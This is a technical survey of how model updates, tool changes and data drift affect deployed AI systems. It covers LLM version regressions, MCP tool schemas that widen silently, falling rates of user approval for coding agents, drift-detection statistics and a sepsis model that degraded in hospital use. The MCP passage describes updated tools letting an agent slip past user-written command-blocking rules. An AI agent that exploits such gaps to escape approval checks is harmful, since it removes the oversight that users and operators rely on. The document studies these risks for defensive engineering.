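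Ordinary retraining does little to preserve compatibility. One test compared models trained on 200 examples with new ones trained on 5,000, for predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. All the new models performed better overall, but their compatibility with the old ones was only 40 to 76 per cent.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

L꜀ = L + λD

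L is the usual training loss, D is the loss on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how much those cases count. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. Unless a provider knows which cases its users trust the system to handle, it has to avoid new errors everywhere, which is much harder than concentrating on those cases.

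### What language-model updates do to applications

Many applications call a language model over the internet, and its provider replaces the model every few months. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how this affects callers. They asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 questions, putting each question to each model 50 times because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

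| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

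In every row, results got reliably worse on some questions, even where the average rose. When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions at random, their method detected almost no reliable changes, so chance doesn't explain these figures. The percentages are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose question sets that were neither very easy nor very hard for the models.

In the last row, the newest model lost 3.9 points on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 under looser marking that ignored some details of formatting. A person reading the answers might notice nothing, while a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. The provider therefore can't say whether such an update is safe without knowing which kind of caller it has.

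A model update is most likely to disrupt behaviour that callers rely on but haven't specified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that developers had either stated in their prompts or left out. Performance fell in 22.9 per cent of cases. Among unstated requirements, 5.9 per cent got worse by more than 20 per cent, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement in the prompt only partly solves this, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as more were added.

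Returning to the old version can also do harm. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8 per cent of the newer one's. If a team has built on the new version for a few months, reversing the update may therefore break more than the update did.

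### Tools that accept more than before

AI agents call tools as well as models. Many find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes each tool's name, description and schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. Once the user approves a tool, the agent can call it on the user's behalf.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a tool can meet the usual standard of compatibility and still exceed what the user approved. A new release of Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on the user's computer, let the agent choose the command interpreter. Every old call still worked, but a rule the user had written to block dangerous commands in one interpreter might not block them in another. This is like the payment program's missing rejection, because the tool's earlier inability to switch interpreters had protected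 the user.

The team compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 changes to tool schemas that kept all old calls valid. Of these changes, 412 let the tool accept something new, and at least 76 affected an input that controls what the agent acts on, where it sends data or how it runs a command. Most of the serious changes came from a few servers, so the rate may be very different on other servers.

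Ameur and colleagues could determine the behaviour of six client programs, and none of them asks the user to approve a tool again after the tool changes. They also calculated how often clients would have asked users about existing tools under different rules.

| Ask the user again when | Questions asked | Of the 412 widenings, how many pass unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
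| The schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| Some old calls may stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The tool may accept something new | 645 | 0 |

The last rule, the team's own, leads to only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule because it requires none when a tool merely becomes more restrictive. Such a change may break a program but gives the agent no new power. No rule in the table helps if the tool's behavior changes while its schema stays the same.

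Even a harmless addition can confuse an agent, because a language model reads the whole list of tools before choosing one, whereas a conventional program ignores functions it doesn't use. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how changes to tools affect agents. In 515 servers, they found that 32.5 per cent of the original tools had changed by the latest version and 22.1 per cent had been removed. They then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 per cent.

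Adding or modifying tools did the most damage, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. This is nearly the opposite of the rule for ordinary software, where additions are safe and removals break callers. Newer models may handle such changes better, and real changes may differ from the simulated ones, but the result suggests that a provider can't assume an agent will be unaffected just because every old call still works.

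### How callers can test an update

The usual defence is regression testing, which means running a fixed set of cases before and after a change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running them whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. The new answers may be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not contain new factual errors, leak private data or answer requests that the application should refuse.

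Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, want each caller to set its own conditions for accepting an update. For an assistant that writes code, these might be a pass rate above 95 per cent on database tasks, correct formatting every time and no security violations. The caller tests each category separately, so better database code can't compensate for a security hole. If the update fails in any category, the caller holds it back until someone has reviewed it.

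Researchers tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable, but tasks with a strict output format often broke. One function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a security check the next day. The researchers think the provider may have made an unannounced change, but the failure may also have been chance, since they ran each prompt only three to five times. A case that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of failing at least once in five runs, even if nothing has changed.

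Xu and Wu's data show how misleading a single run is. Across all their comparisons, 202 questions got reliably worse. A team that ran each question once per version would have seen 175 go from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions. The team would have missed the other 115 of the 202.

If callers could predict which cases an update will break, they could test only those or keep the old model for them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign across six updates. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer worked better. No single sign worked everywhere, so a caller has to find out which one suits its own task.

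After an extension, callers also have to add cases from the new region to their fixed set. The payment program's owners need some French invoices even if they don't intend to accept them, because their users may send them anyway.

### People who come to rely on a service

A human caller can start using a service differently even when the service has not been updated. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the figure was over 40 per cent after 750 sessions.

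The effect on safety can be large. Suppose a user who approves each action catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and harmful actions are equally common in all sessions. When 20 per cent of sessions run without approval, 28 per cent of harmful actions get through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the share of sessions without approval rises to 40 per cent, 46 per cent get through. The agent is the same, but its actual domain has moved, and a safety case that relied on user approval now relies on a check that happens in 60 per cent of sessions instead of 80.

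Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted by The Greek Courier, says some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. It also suggests that models can handle more independence than users give them. The people who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on the agent than those who give up early, so the figures may overstate how much any one person changes.

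Interrupting an agent can stop a long task that is going wrong, but unlike approving actions beforehand, it may come too late for an action that takes effect at once, such as deleting a file. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who stepped in mostly did so to correct a misunderstood task rather than to stop a risky action. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A provider that measures only how carefully users read the code would overestimate how well they supervise the agent.

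Developers have a reason to check human callers at intervals as well as after updates. They could compare how often these callers approve, interrupt and reverse the agent's actions with what the safety case assumes. If the two no longer match, the developers can restore an approval step for the riskiest actions or find evidence that the agent is safe without it.

### The case against retesting everyone

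Retesting every caller after every change is often impractical, more because of the work of preparing the tests than because of the computing. Xu and Wu's published averages imply that testing one model took 45,000 answers and about 73 million tokens, which many companies could afford. But Xu and Wu used public questions with known answers and automatic marking. Most callers would have to write their own cases and decide what counts as a correct answer, and a small company may never do that.

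Providers also can't test callers they don't know about. Change impact analysis won't find these callers, because it follows recorded links and nobody has recorded a link to them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents in a system, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Retesting every caller is realistic in the first setting. In the second, it requires an agreement about who tests what, and in the third, nobody is in a position to organise it.

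Published contracts are the most promising way to avoid rechecking every caller, because they divide the work between the provider and the callers. Suppose a service has 1,000 callers and 12 updates a year. Retesting every caller after each update takes 12,000 checks. With a contract, the provider checks each update against the terms and each caller checks once that its use stays within them, for a total of 1,012 checks. A contract also limits what the provider has to examine. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that without a defined operating envelope, a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks.

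Callers can safely go unchecked after an update only if the update refines the contract and callers rely on nothing outside it. Both conditions are achievable for ordinary code, but the evidence is against them for language models. None of the updates that Xu and Wu measured preserved performance on every question, and developers rely on things that their prompts don't mention. A provider could still promise and thoroughly test narrower things, such as the output format, the types of request that the model refuses and the inputs that a tool accepts. These are also what programs most often depend on.

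Version pinning, in which a caller keeps using a named version until it chooses to move, lets callers test when they are ready. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends it wherever providers offer it. But providers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the test. A pinned version's behaviour may also change. Chishti and colleagues cite three faults in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface, including one that sent up to 16 per cent of requests to the wrong place. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, argue that pinning can't keep an agent's behaviour fixed if the agent goes on learning from its work.

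In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version to a few users first. It finds more problems by moving whole callers of different kinds than by moving a random share of the traffic. Suppose an update breaks 5 per cent of the requests from a caller that makes 200 a day. If the provider sends a random 1 per cent of all requests to the new version for a day, about two of that caller's requests will reach it, and there is a 90 per cent chance that both will work. If the provider moves that caller over completely, about ten of its requests will fail on the first day.

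A program that receives an error message will usually report it, but an agent that receives a believable wrong answer may carry on. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from their tools far less often than explicit errors. If most callers are agents, a lack of complaints during a rollout is weak evidence that the update is safe.

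### Layers that limit what needs retesting

Developers can also build a system so that a change in one part matters less to the others. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks for agents based on language models. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home.

- The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
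- The operational layer checks that current conditions are inside the ODD. If one room is closed for a medical procedure, it blocks that visit.
- The functional layer controls the movements themselves, for instance by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all three hold is at least

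p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each of the three layers has a 99.9 per cent probability of holding, the probability that all three hold is at least 99.7 per cent. This bound applies even if the layers tend to fail together. A more exact figure is the probability that the first layer holds, times the probability that the second holds given that the first has, times the probability that the third holds given that the first two have.

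When the developers replace the language model, the structure stays the same, but Bensalem and colleagues say that all the probabilities must come from fresh runs with the new model. The 3/r rule probably understates how many failure-free runs each layer needs, because the steps of an agent's work depend on one another. The proposal is a position paper with no experiments, so nobody knows yet how much retesting the layers would save in practice.

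The reduction in testing should be largest for layers that don't use the language model. If the controller limits the arm's force whatever command it receives, that guarantee already covers a new model's commands. The developers then have to confirm only that the new model can't bypass the controller, and can focus most of their testing on the user layer, where a change of model is likely to matter most.

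## Whether drift can be detected before it does harm

Developers can plan tests around an update because they know when they will release it, but drift follows no schedule. A hospital changes the form on which nurses record blood pressure, or a bus company moves a stop, and the actual domain moves away from the validated one while the system stays the same. A vehicle can often detect a single ODD exit within seconds, but drift shows only in many observations taken together. The harm drift does depends partly on how many observations are needed to detect it.

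### What can change, and what a monitor can see

Let X be what the system observes, Y the right answer and P the probability distribution over both. Covariate shift, as with snow, changes only P(X), and concept shift, as with the red lights in New York, changes only P(Y | X). For the shuttle, more trips at dusk would be a covariate shift, and a new law that gives cyclists priority at a junction that looks no different would be a concept shift. Ullrich and colleagues also list other ways in which P can differ between development and operation:

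- Target shift: P(Y) changes, but P(X | Y) stays the same. More people cross the road, so the shuttle has to stop more often, but they look the same as before.
- Conditional shift: P(X | Y) changes, but P(Y) stays the same. As many people cross as before, now in dark winter coats.
- Domain shift: P(X, Y) changes in any way at all.

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

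A monitor that receives only the system's inputs can estimate only P(X). It will usually detect dusk, dark coats and extra pedestrians, because all three change the mix of images. It can't detect the new law, however many images it collects, because the law doesn't change the images. To detect the law's effect, someone has to supply labels, meaning the right answers for at least some cases.

Ullrich and colleagues think that, in practice, recognising a shift matters more than identifying its kind. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give a good reason to care about the cause as well. They describe a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a faulty database operation has filled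 in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The input data may look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining and the second for a repair.

The team tried two established ways of estimating the model's current score without labels. The first assumes that the customers changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had, but 0.16 when the recording in the database had changed instead, which is worse than the 0.09 from assuming that the score had not moved. The second assumes that the recording changed, and it failed when the customers had changed, with an error of 0.41.

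### Comparing a recent sample with an old one

The usual way to look for a change in P(X) is a two-sample test.

1. Engineers keep a reference sample from a period when the system worked well, and collect a window of recent observations.
2. If the observations are images or text, they replace each one with a shorter list of numbers, usually a neural network's embedding or output. A test on raw pixels would need far more data.
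3. They calculate a distance between the two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one variable at a time and uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many variables together. With k as a measure of how similar two observations are,

   MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

4. They mix the samples, split them at random and recalculate the distance, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
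5. If the p-value is below a threshold, often 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared many combinations of dimensionality reduction and statistical tests for detecting drift. Running two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best. Much of the later work builds on this approach.

A threshold of 0.05 suits a test that engineers run once. If they run it every day for 30 days and nothing changes, they have a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and in a year they should expect about 18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated this kind of daily monitoring with census records. The population stability index (PSI), a measure popular with banks, did worst. It sorts a variable into bins and adds up

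PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 indicates drift. With no drift, the index exceeded 0.2 on all 30 days when the sample was 50 people a day, on 12 days when it was 150, and on fewer than two when it was 200. Small samples cause more false alarms because, with ten equally full bins, chance alone produces a PSI of roughly 9/n for a sample of n people, which is 0.18 for 50 people and 0.045 for 200.

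MMD, by contrast, hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed nearly every real shift, even when Singh moved people's ages by 20 years. The KS test did best, raising less than one false alarm in 30 days and detecting up to 90 per cent of drift days. These results come from one dataset with one shifted variable, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, meant to correct for testing many variables, greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it.

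### Dusk and roadworks over 500 trips

Suppose the shuttle fleet makes 500 trips a month, and the share of trips at dusk rises from 2 to 9 per cent. At the same time, the share of trips that encounter a construction zone rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

| | Dusk trips | Trips with a construction zone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected in 500 trips before | 10 | 0.05 |
| Expected in 500 trips after | 45 | 0.25 |
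| Standard deviation before | 3.1 | 0.22 |
| Chance of seeing none after the change | Practically zero | 78% |

The rise in dusk trips is about 11 standard deviations, so a simple test can detect it. The rise in construction zones is slightly larger in relative terms, fivefold compared with 4.5-fold, but in most months the records contain no construction zones. Finding one in a month's records is weak evidence of a rise, because that would have happened in one month in twenty before the change.

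More data would make the change easier to detect. In 10,000 trips, the fleet should meet an average of one roadworks zone at the old rate and five at the new one. If the developers raise an alarm at four or more, they have a 73 per cent chance of catching the change and a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. But this fleet takes 20 months to make 10,000 trips. An operator running 10,000 trips a day could apply the same test after one day, but only to a change that affects its whole fleet. If the roadworks are all in one suburb, only trips in that suburb count.

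Hospitals may also need many images to detect drift. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially increased the share of male patients in a set of chest X-rays. With samples of 500 images, their best test never came close to detecting the change. With 4,000 images, it detected the change only when the increase reached 40 per cent. A small clinic may need months to take that many X-rays.

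### Tests that accumulate evidence

A sequential test carries evidence forward instead of starting afresh each month. A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each trip, the monitor multiplies the score by the probability of what it observed if the drift is real, divided by the probability of the same observation if nothing has changed. For the shuttle, each dusk trip multiplies the score by 0.09/0.02 = 4.5, and each other trip multiplies it by 0.91/0.98 ≈ 0.93.

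If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.02 × 4.5 + 0.98 × 0.93), so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. With an alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks it.

If the dusk share really has risen to 9 per cent, the score reaches 20 after 44 to 66 trips on average, or about three or four days. The same test for construction zones takes 7,400 to 11,400 trips, or 15 to 23 months, and by then the shuttles will have driven through about four to six zones. Accumulating evidence therefore removes the problem of repeated testing, but detection is still slow when events are rare.

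These delays assume that drift starts when monitoring does. After a long quiet period, the score will be close to zero and take much longer to climb. A CUSUM chart, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions among the methods for clinical AI, avoids this by keeping the score from falling below its starting value. In exchange, it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur. The calculation also treats trips as independent, but dusk trips cluster every evening. A real monitor would have to count evenings rather than trips, or compare each day with the same day last year.

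### Testing for harm instead of change

A rise in dusk trips is harmless if the shuttle drives as well at dusk as at noon. To find out whether the system now makes more mistakes, the developers need labels, which are usually scarce because a person has to check each case.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. A second model guesses the answers for the unlabelled cases. The monitor calculates the error rate from these guesses, then corrects it by checking how far the guesses were off on the labelled cases:

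estimate = error rate on unlabelled cases, by the guesses + (true error rate on labelled cases − error rate on labelled cases, by the guesses)

Suppose the system's estimated error rate, based on the second model's guesses, is 12 per cent on the unlabelled cases and 10 per cent on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 15 per cent. The corrected estimate is then 12 + (15 − 10) = 17 per cent. The correction removes the bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate steadier, so the monitor can reach a conclusion sooner. The full method automatically gives the guesses less weight when they turn out to be uninformative.

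The alarm rule compares two bounds. U₀ is an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, and Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate from the start of monitoring to time t. The monitor raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the deterioration that the developers are willing to tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times together with probability 1 − δ_T, and the upper bound holds with probability 1 − δ_S. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T.

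Zhang and colleagues tested a drift monitor on an image classifier, using increasingly noisy pictures, and on a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. At each step, the monitor got one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm, labelled and unlabelled cases | Alarm, labelled cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
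| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

On the images, a method that used only unlabelled cases raised no alarm in the time available. With the language model, the alarm came earlier when the guesser was better, on average at step 509 with the weakest guesser and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

The unlabelled cases cut the delay after the limit by about a fifth on the images and an eighth on the questions. This helps, but the language model had still been failing on the harder questions for 300 steps, or 4,800 cases, before the alarm. The default settings also allow up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a safety team that wanted 5 per cent would wait longer.

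Another delay comes from averaging over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 steps with a 10 per cent error rate, the tolerance is 5 points, and the error rate jumps to 20 per cent. The average passes 15 per cent only after another 1,000 steps, and the monitor can't be confident of this until even later. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they want to detect lasting deterioration rather than brief lapses. For a vehicle, it would make sense to restart the average each time the ODD is extended and keep a separate one for each new region. The labelled cases must also be a random sample. If clinicians label only the patients who worry them, the correction will be wrong.

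Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, object that even a rise in risk may not mean that anything needs changing. They test whether the decision in force is still close to the best one available:

gap = expected cost of the current decision − expected cost of the best decision under current conditions

In their example, a city has drawn its police districts to balance demand. If demand doubles everywhere, response times get worse but the boundaries are still the best possible. If demand moves to one corner of the city, the boundaries should move too. Checking whether the current design is still the best possible is the right way to decide whether to redesign something, but it is not enough for safety. A shuttle that has become dangerous in thick fog is still dangerous even if no other software would do better. In that case the developers should take it off the road in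 fog rather than retrain it.

### Indicators for rare conditions

Roadworks are too rare for any test on proportions, and rare conditions also tend to have the fewest training examples, a shortage that blind-spot mass measures. Developers therefore need more information from each encounter, and safety performance indicators are a way to get it. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) recommends attaching an indicator to each claim in the safety case.

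Suppose the safety case says that a shuttle enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes. If that is true, the chance that it enters the first closed lane it meets is below 0.1 per cent, and the chance that it enters at least one of the first 20 is only about 2 per cent. The developers should therefore investigate after a single entry, even though they don't know whether roadworks have become more common. For Waymo's cars on freeways, a threshold of one entry would have prompted an investigation on 11 April 2026, before the other 15 entries in the earlier table.

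An indicator can disprove a claim that failures are rare much faster than it can confirm one. Twenty closures without an entry, for example, are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

The safety standard UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the rate of incidents, from leading ones, which give a warning before anyone is hurt. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives the number of low-confidence classifications as an example of a leading indicator. Near misses are another natural choice because they are much more common than injuries. If a fleet has ten near misses and 0.2 injuries a month, and both rates double, the rise in near misses is easy to see. At the old rate, a month with twenty or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 months. Injuries would rise from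 one to two every five months, which nobody would notice for a year or more.

Near misses can give early warning of injuries only if the two rise together. A change that makes minor conflicts more frequent, such as busier pavements, may not affect serious crashes. A fleet can also record fewer near misses because its sensors have become less reliable at detecting them.

BMW monitors its Level 3 system for events that should be unusual whatever their cause. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. The company may therefore find a new kind of problem from its first few cases, before there are enough for a statistical test.

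### False alarms and missed harm

Researchers who compare drift detectors keep finding both false alarms and missed drifts. *What Changed?* (2026) set each detector, where possible, to raise no false alarms on data without drift, and then tested it on simulated data with drift. Two well-known detectors, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting. Another, ADWIN, missed 60 per cent of the drifts in one benchmark. These detectors track the model's mistakes, so they need labels, and people usually take their alarms to mean that the model should be retrained. Every one that the researchers could calibrate also raised the alarm when the mix of inputs had changed but the right answer to any given input had not. A model can make more mistakes in that situation because hard cases have become more common.

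Unnecessary retraining can also do harm. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn continuously and reset themselves at each alarm. In nearly all the combinations tested, many false alarms made the models worse, because each reset erased what the model had learned.

Monitors that judge one input at a time are quick but imprecise. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images, the single-image monitors would also have flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the familiar ones. Two-sample tests generally did better as the window grew from 16 to 64 images, but a drone has to collect those images before it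 can react.

A monitor can also look effective because it sends almost everything to a human reviewer. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes a drift monitor added to software that recognises faked voices. One detector accepted 59 per cent of the fakes in an older dataset without the monitor and less than 1 per cent with it, but the monitor sent 99.7 per cent of all recordings in that dataset for review. Even on recordings from the same benchmark as its training data, it sent 78 per cent. That review load could suit a forensic laboratory with a few recordings a week, but it would hardly suit a bank's telephone line.

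Results on real hospital data are more mixed. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 conditions, hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The alarm was still reasonable, because this average can stay level while the model does badly on patients with a new disease.

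In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their method for detecting shifts in the data needed no labels. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. It did find a shift when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's predictions had in fact become worse for some patients. With one of these changes, the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. A label-free method can therefore detect harmful drift, at least when the cause is a visible change in the inputs.

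### A sepsis model that drifted

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds in that time. One of the systems warns emergency and ward staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Sepsis model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
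|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| First six months | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| Later | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

Calibration concerns whether the predicted risks are correct as numbers. If the model says 20 per cent, about 20 in 100 such patients should develop sepsis. The slope and intercept describe a line between predicted and actual risk on the log-odds scale:

ln( actual / (1 − actual) ) = intercept + slope × ln( predicted / (1 − predicted) )

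A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If both later figures come from the same line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80 per cent had an actual risk of about 63 per cent, and one with a predicted risk of 5 per cent had an actual risk of about 8 per cent. Staff who act on a fixed threshold would then have answered too many alarms for some patients and missed other patients.

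In the first six months, the AUROC fell by only 0.01, well within its margin of error, because the model still ranked patients in nearly the right order. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would not have noticed the drift. Similarly, in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model's average AUROC over six simulated years was slightly higher than in training, but its daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

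Missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which measurements were available were all clearly associated with the sepsis model's decline, while changes in patients' age, sex and other demographics had almost no association with it. A hospital can measure these data problems without knowing who developed sepsis, so Kopanitsa recommends them as early warnings. They are easy to track and worth having, but calibration and data quality deteriorated over the same months, so the figures can't establish that one caused the other.

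Kopanitsa also blames the wait for labels. For the sepsis model the wait seems a minor problem, because the diagnosis was available within 3 to 14 days while the decline took months. A monthly calibration check would have caught the decline almost as early as any other signal. The wait matters more for the organisation's diagnostic model, whose labels took two to eight weeks.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that models predicting kidney injury, delirium and sepsis performed stably at two hospitals from 2018 to 2021. But it measured performance by AUROC, which can stay level while calibration fails.

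### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly expect monitoring after approval, but don't specify much of the method. The United Nations' approach to automated driving includes in-service monitoring and reporting. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says this should indicate early when a vehicle responds differently from the system that passed the assessment. The UN rules for automated lane keeping already require manufacturers to monitor their fleets, according to BMW's framework.

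Kopanitsa writes that regulators emphasise continued monitoring of medical AI devices, but that existing frameworks give little guidance on detecting deterioration when labels are late or incomplete. Developers have begun to set their own thresholds. *AEGIS*, a scheme designed around American and European rules, grades drift on a scale with an alarm at 0.9 and rejects any version of its example sepsis model that detects less than 65 per cent of cases. Many hospitals do much less monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 58.1 per cent of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection.

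When an AI works alone, no doctor checks its output, so a source of labels is also lost. For software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images. By the 3/r rule, finding no missed abnormalities in 300 of these images would show that the software misses abnormalities in fewer than 1 in 100 images. The paper says adverse event reports would probably not be enough, because doctors and hospitals file so few.

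### What an alarm should lead to

Current methods are good at detecting changes in common conditions but poor at detecting changes in rare ones. Detecting a change in the right answers takes as long as getting the labels. The best response depends on the kind of drift.

| Drift | What reveals it | Likely delay | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs go missing or arrive late | Counts of missing and delayed data | Hours or days | Repair the data supply |
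| A common condition becomes more common | Two-sample or sequential test on inputs | Tens to thousands of cases | Check that the condition is in the validated domain, and restrict it if not |
| The right answer changes for familiar inputs | Labelled cases | The wait for labels, plus often hundreds of them | Restrict the system, then retrain it |
| A rare condition becomes more common | Pooled counts from a large fleet | Thousands of trips or more | Review every encounter |
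| The system fails in a rare condition | Safety performance indicator | One or a few failures | Exclude the condition until the system passes new tests |

In serious cases, developers should narrow the domain before they fully diagnose the drift, because they can do it at once and undo it later. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert that hospitals had to switch off entirely during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to changes in the patients.

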